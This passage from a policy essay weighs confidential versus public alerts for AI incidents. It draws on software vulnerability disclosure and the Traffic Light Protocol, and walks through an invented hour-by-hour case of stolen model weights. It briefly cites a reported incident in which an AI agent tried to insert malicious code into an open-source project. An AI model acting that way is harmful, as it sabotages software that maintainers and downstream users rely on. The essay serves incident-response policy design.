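An alert can also expose secrets. Even if it names no company, it may identify the developer. If a government learned of a theft by reading a foreign agency's messages, a precise warning could reveal that it had access to them.

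The effect on candour is harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes information sharing as informal and continuous, and incident reporting as usually one-way and required by law. If an engineer's informal remark to a safety institute could end up in a public warning, the company's lawyers will want to read it first, so it may arrive late or not at all.

Some regimes protect candour by limiting the consequences of a report. Under aviation rules, accident investigators aim to learn from what happened and keep that work separate from questions of blame. India has proposed the same approach for AI. Schwab and colleagues found that its 2025 AI governance guidelines would create a national incident database in which a report carries no threat of a penalty. A separate framework for Indian finance recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage firms to disclose failures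 early.

Protection from penalties doesn't require secrecy from the public. An authority can warn people about a danger without publishing the report it received. The alert needs to include only the danger and what to do about it, so it can leave out the company's training methods, its first guesses about the cause and the names of its staff, all of which the report might contain.

### The people whom no government channel reaches

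The strongest reason to publish an alert is that governments don't know how to contact most of the people at risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Governments could not have reached all the owners through a list of contact points. GovAI's list of recent AI incidents includes an agent's attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Volunteers in several countries may maintain such a project, and other people build its code into products without telling anyone, so no ministry would know whom to contact.

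GovAI also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the firms that agents had attacked, and government evaluators. These disclosures were voluntary, and none of the incidents came to light through existing reporting laws.

Public databases don't fill this gap. They are useful to researchers but far too slow for someone whose server is under attack. The OECD's incident monitor processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, but according to Gomez and colleagues, it takes one to four days to process an event and doesn't verify what the articles report. Editors add most entries to the AI Incident Database, a public archive, weeks or months after the incident. Both depend heavily on journalists and receive no structured reports from AI developers.

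Whether an alert helps depends largely on how many people can act on it. Let *r*₀ be the chance that an unprotected organisation suffers an attack without an alert, *r*₁ the higher chance once attackers have read the alert, and *a* the share of organisations that protect themselves because of it. The alert reduces the number of successful attacks if

(1 − *a*) × *r*₁ < *r*₀.

Suppose confidential channels miss 8,000 organisations, and a public alert would raise the risk of attack for each unprotected one from 2% to 3%. Without the alert, 160 are attacked. With it, 144 are attacked if 40% act on the alert, but 192 if only 20% do. The alert is worth issuing if more than a third act on it. If the authority withholds the technical details, so that the risk rises only to 2.2%, about 9% is enough. An alert should therefore say little about how the attack works and include at least one instruction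 that an ordinary administrator can follow the same day.

### How software security handles the same conflict

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise that people who find software flaws have settled on after decades of argument about publication. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. Both keep it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the maker writes a fix, and then they publish. If the maker doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.

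The embargo has a deadline, so the maker can't postpone publication forever. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, whether or not a repair exists. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows seven days, because secrecy then mainly protects the attackers. If the maker repairs the flaw by the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the repair.

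In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists without revealing its details. Within about a week of telling the maker, it publishes the maker's name, the product and the deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker find the flaw. An AI alert could begin the same way.

For sharing before publication, security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that a sender puts on a message:

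- *Red* is for the named recipients only.
- *Amber* lets recipients tell people in their own organisation, and its clients, who need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- *Green* allows sharing within a wider professional community.
- *Clear* allows anyone to publish the message.

A ministry that receives a message marked amber knows immediately that it may warn its hospitals but not brief the press. The nuclear convention lets a state mark follow-up details as confidential, but it has no label for information between confidential and public.

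The disclosure deadlines seem to get software makers to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a maker almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported in 2022 that makers had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it had reported to them under its 90-day deadline since 2019. Those makers were mostly large companies dealing with a well-known team, so a small firm's record would probably be worse.

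Embargoed information leaks, especially when many people know it. In June 2017 researchers privately told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most modern computers. The companies planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to public code, and the news came out six days early. Intel had not told the US government's cyber emergency team before then, although The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers, including Chinese companies.

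Labels also rely on trust. Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security firms early notice of flaws so they can prepare defences. In August 2025 it stopped sending sample attack code to some Chinese members, after attackers exploited its SharePoint software and the company investigated a possible leak. Chinese rules require makers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, so a confidential message to a company may not stay there. Notifying every government would carry the same risk on a larger scale.

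The voluntary custom is also becoming law. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to tell affected users about flaws that attackers are exploiting. If a maker fails to do so in time, a national computer security team may tell users itself. AI proposals lack such a fallback.

An embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed would never end for stolen model weights. The company can close the hole the thief used, but the thief still has the copy. The deadline must instead depend on how long defenders need to prepare, and on whether anyone can still stop the thief from copying the weights again.

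### A theft of model weights, hour by hour

Arden and Belmar, the invented neighbours from the outbreak example, can illustrate a full route. A company in Arden has trained a model that is very good at finding ways into computer systems. Anyone who held the weights could easily remove its safeguards. In this scenario, both countries have accepted a duty to notify, and an international alert desk is staffed at all hours.

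The last column separates steps that an existing proposal supplies from additions that none of them contains.

| Hour | What happens | Model for the rule | Who knows by then | Already proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company's logs show a large, unexplained transfer to a rented server in Belmar. | Record-keeping duties | The company | Yes, by GovAI |
| 6 | Engineers confirm that the files are the weights. The duty to report begins, although nobody has suffered harm. | The health rules' list of four diseases | The company | Yes, by Gomez and colleagues |
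| 20 | The company tells Arden's AI agency, within a 24-hour limit, and adds a timeline of events. | Rules for laboratory leaks | Arden's government | Yes, by *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* |
| 30 | Arden notifies the desk and Belmar. The notice covers the type of model and where the files went, but not how the thief got in. | Health Article 6 and nuclear Article 2 | The desk and Belmar | Partly, by Just Security, which has a deadline but no desk |
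| 36 | The desk asks the cloud provider and an outside laboratory that once tested the model to check Arden's account. | Health Articles 9 and 10 | The same, and the two firms | Addition |
| 40 | Belmar seizes the server. Its logs show that the thief has sent a copy to a third country, which investigators can't yet identify. | A minimum duty to respond | The same | Yes, by Just Security |
| 44 | Containment has failed, so the desk tells all governments. An amber label lets them warn banks, hospitals and power companies. | Health Article 11 and the Traffic Light Protocol | All governments and some operators | Partly, by OpenAI, which suggests secure channels to such operators |
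| 48 | The company tells the maker of the software through which the thief entered. A seven-day deadline starts. | Vulnerability disclosure | The same, and the maker | Addition |
| 50 | The head of the desk proposes a public alert and consults Arden, which objects that the thief would learn of the investigation. | Health Article 12 | The same | Addition |
| 74 | After 24 hours without agreement, three outside experts give advice and the head of the desk decides to publish. | Health Article 12, with half the waiting time | The same | Addition |
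| 76 | The desk warns the public. | Health Article 11 and NIS2 | Everyone | Addition |
| 216 | The maker publishes the flaw and a repair. If it doesn't, the desk publishes the flaw. | Vulnerability disclosure and the Cyber Resilience Act | Everyone | Addition |

All governments learn of the theft 38 hours after the company confirms it, and the public learns of it 32 hours later. Under California's current law, the company would not yet have to report the theft to anyone, because nobody has died or been injured.

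*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) is the source of the 24-hour limit at hour 20. It proposes that an AI company quickly notify a government agency, which would coordinate containment if necessary. American laboratories already have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health when an organism escapes containment, and must give enough detail for officials to understand the consequences. The paper also cites nuclear operators, who must keep reporting as an emergency develops. The company in Arden would have to send the same kind of updates, so it could correct its first account without penalty.

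The public alert at hour 76 needs criteria. A workable rule would let the head of the desk publish it if people outside the confidential channels can do something to protect themselves and the alert doesn't reveal a security hole that the company could still close within a few days. This case meets both conditions. The alert would describe the model's general abilities, tell administrators to install overdue patches and check remote access, and ask websites that host AI models to look for the stolen files. This search would find only unaltered copies, because a thief can change the weights slightly so that they no longer match the originals.

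Arden can have details removed from the alert but can't stop it. This is a compromise between the health rules, under which an objection only delays an emergency declaration, and the nuclear convention, which protects confidential details. Arden's concern about the investigation is real, and the 24-hour delay gives its police a last chance to find the copy. If the weights appeared on a public file-sharing site at hour 52, the desk would publish the alert at once, because secrecy would no longer protect anything.

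The public also has to believe the alert. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* presents this mainly as a problem of trust and communication, asking, "Who speaks to the public when false messages are flooding their feeds?" A thief with a capable model could produce hundreds of fake warnings, some of them telling administrators to install malicious software. The desk could reduce this risk by publishing every alert at one known address with a digital signature, and by having each government's contact point repeat the text.

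Now suppose the company says nothing. At hour 200 a security firm sees someone offering the weights for sale and tells the desk, which asks Arden to verify the claim within 24 hours. If the law required the company to keep logs, Arden's agency finds the unexplained transfer in them. If Arden doesn't reply, the desk can ask the seller's potential targets and the outside laboratory for evidence, and issue a public alert based on what it finds. The public still hears, though much later than in the first version. Without the right to use other sources, the desk would have to wait for Arden.

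The route is weakest when a government stole the weights. Elmgren and Koh would keep such acts out of their channel, but a desk that serves every country often won't know in the first two days who took the weights. Its notice at hour 44 might go to the government that has them, which would then learn how much Arden knows. The desk can limit the damage by leaving the investigation out of its notices and accusing no one. The banks and hospitals would need the same warning whoever held the copy.
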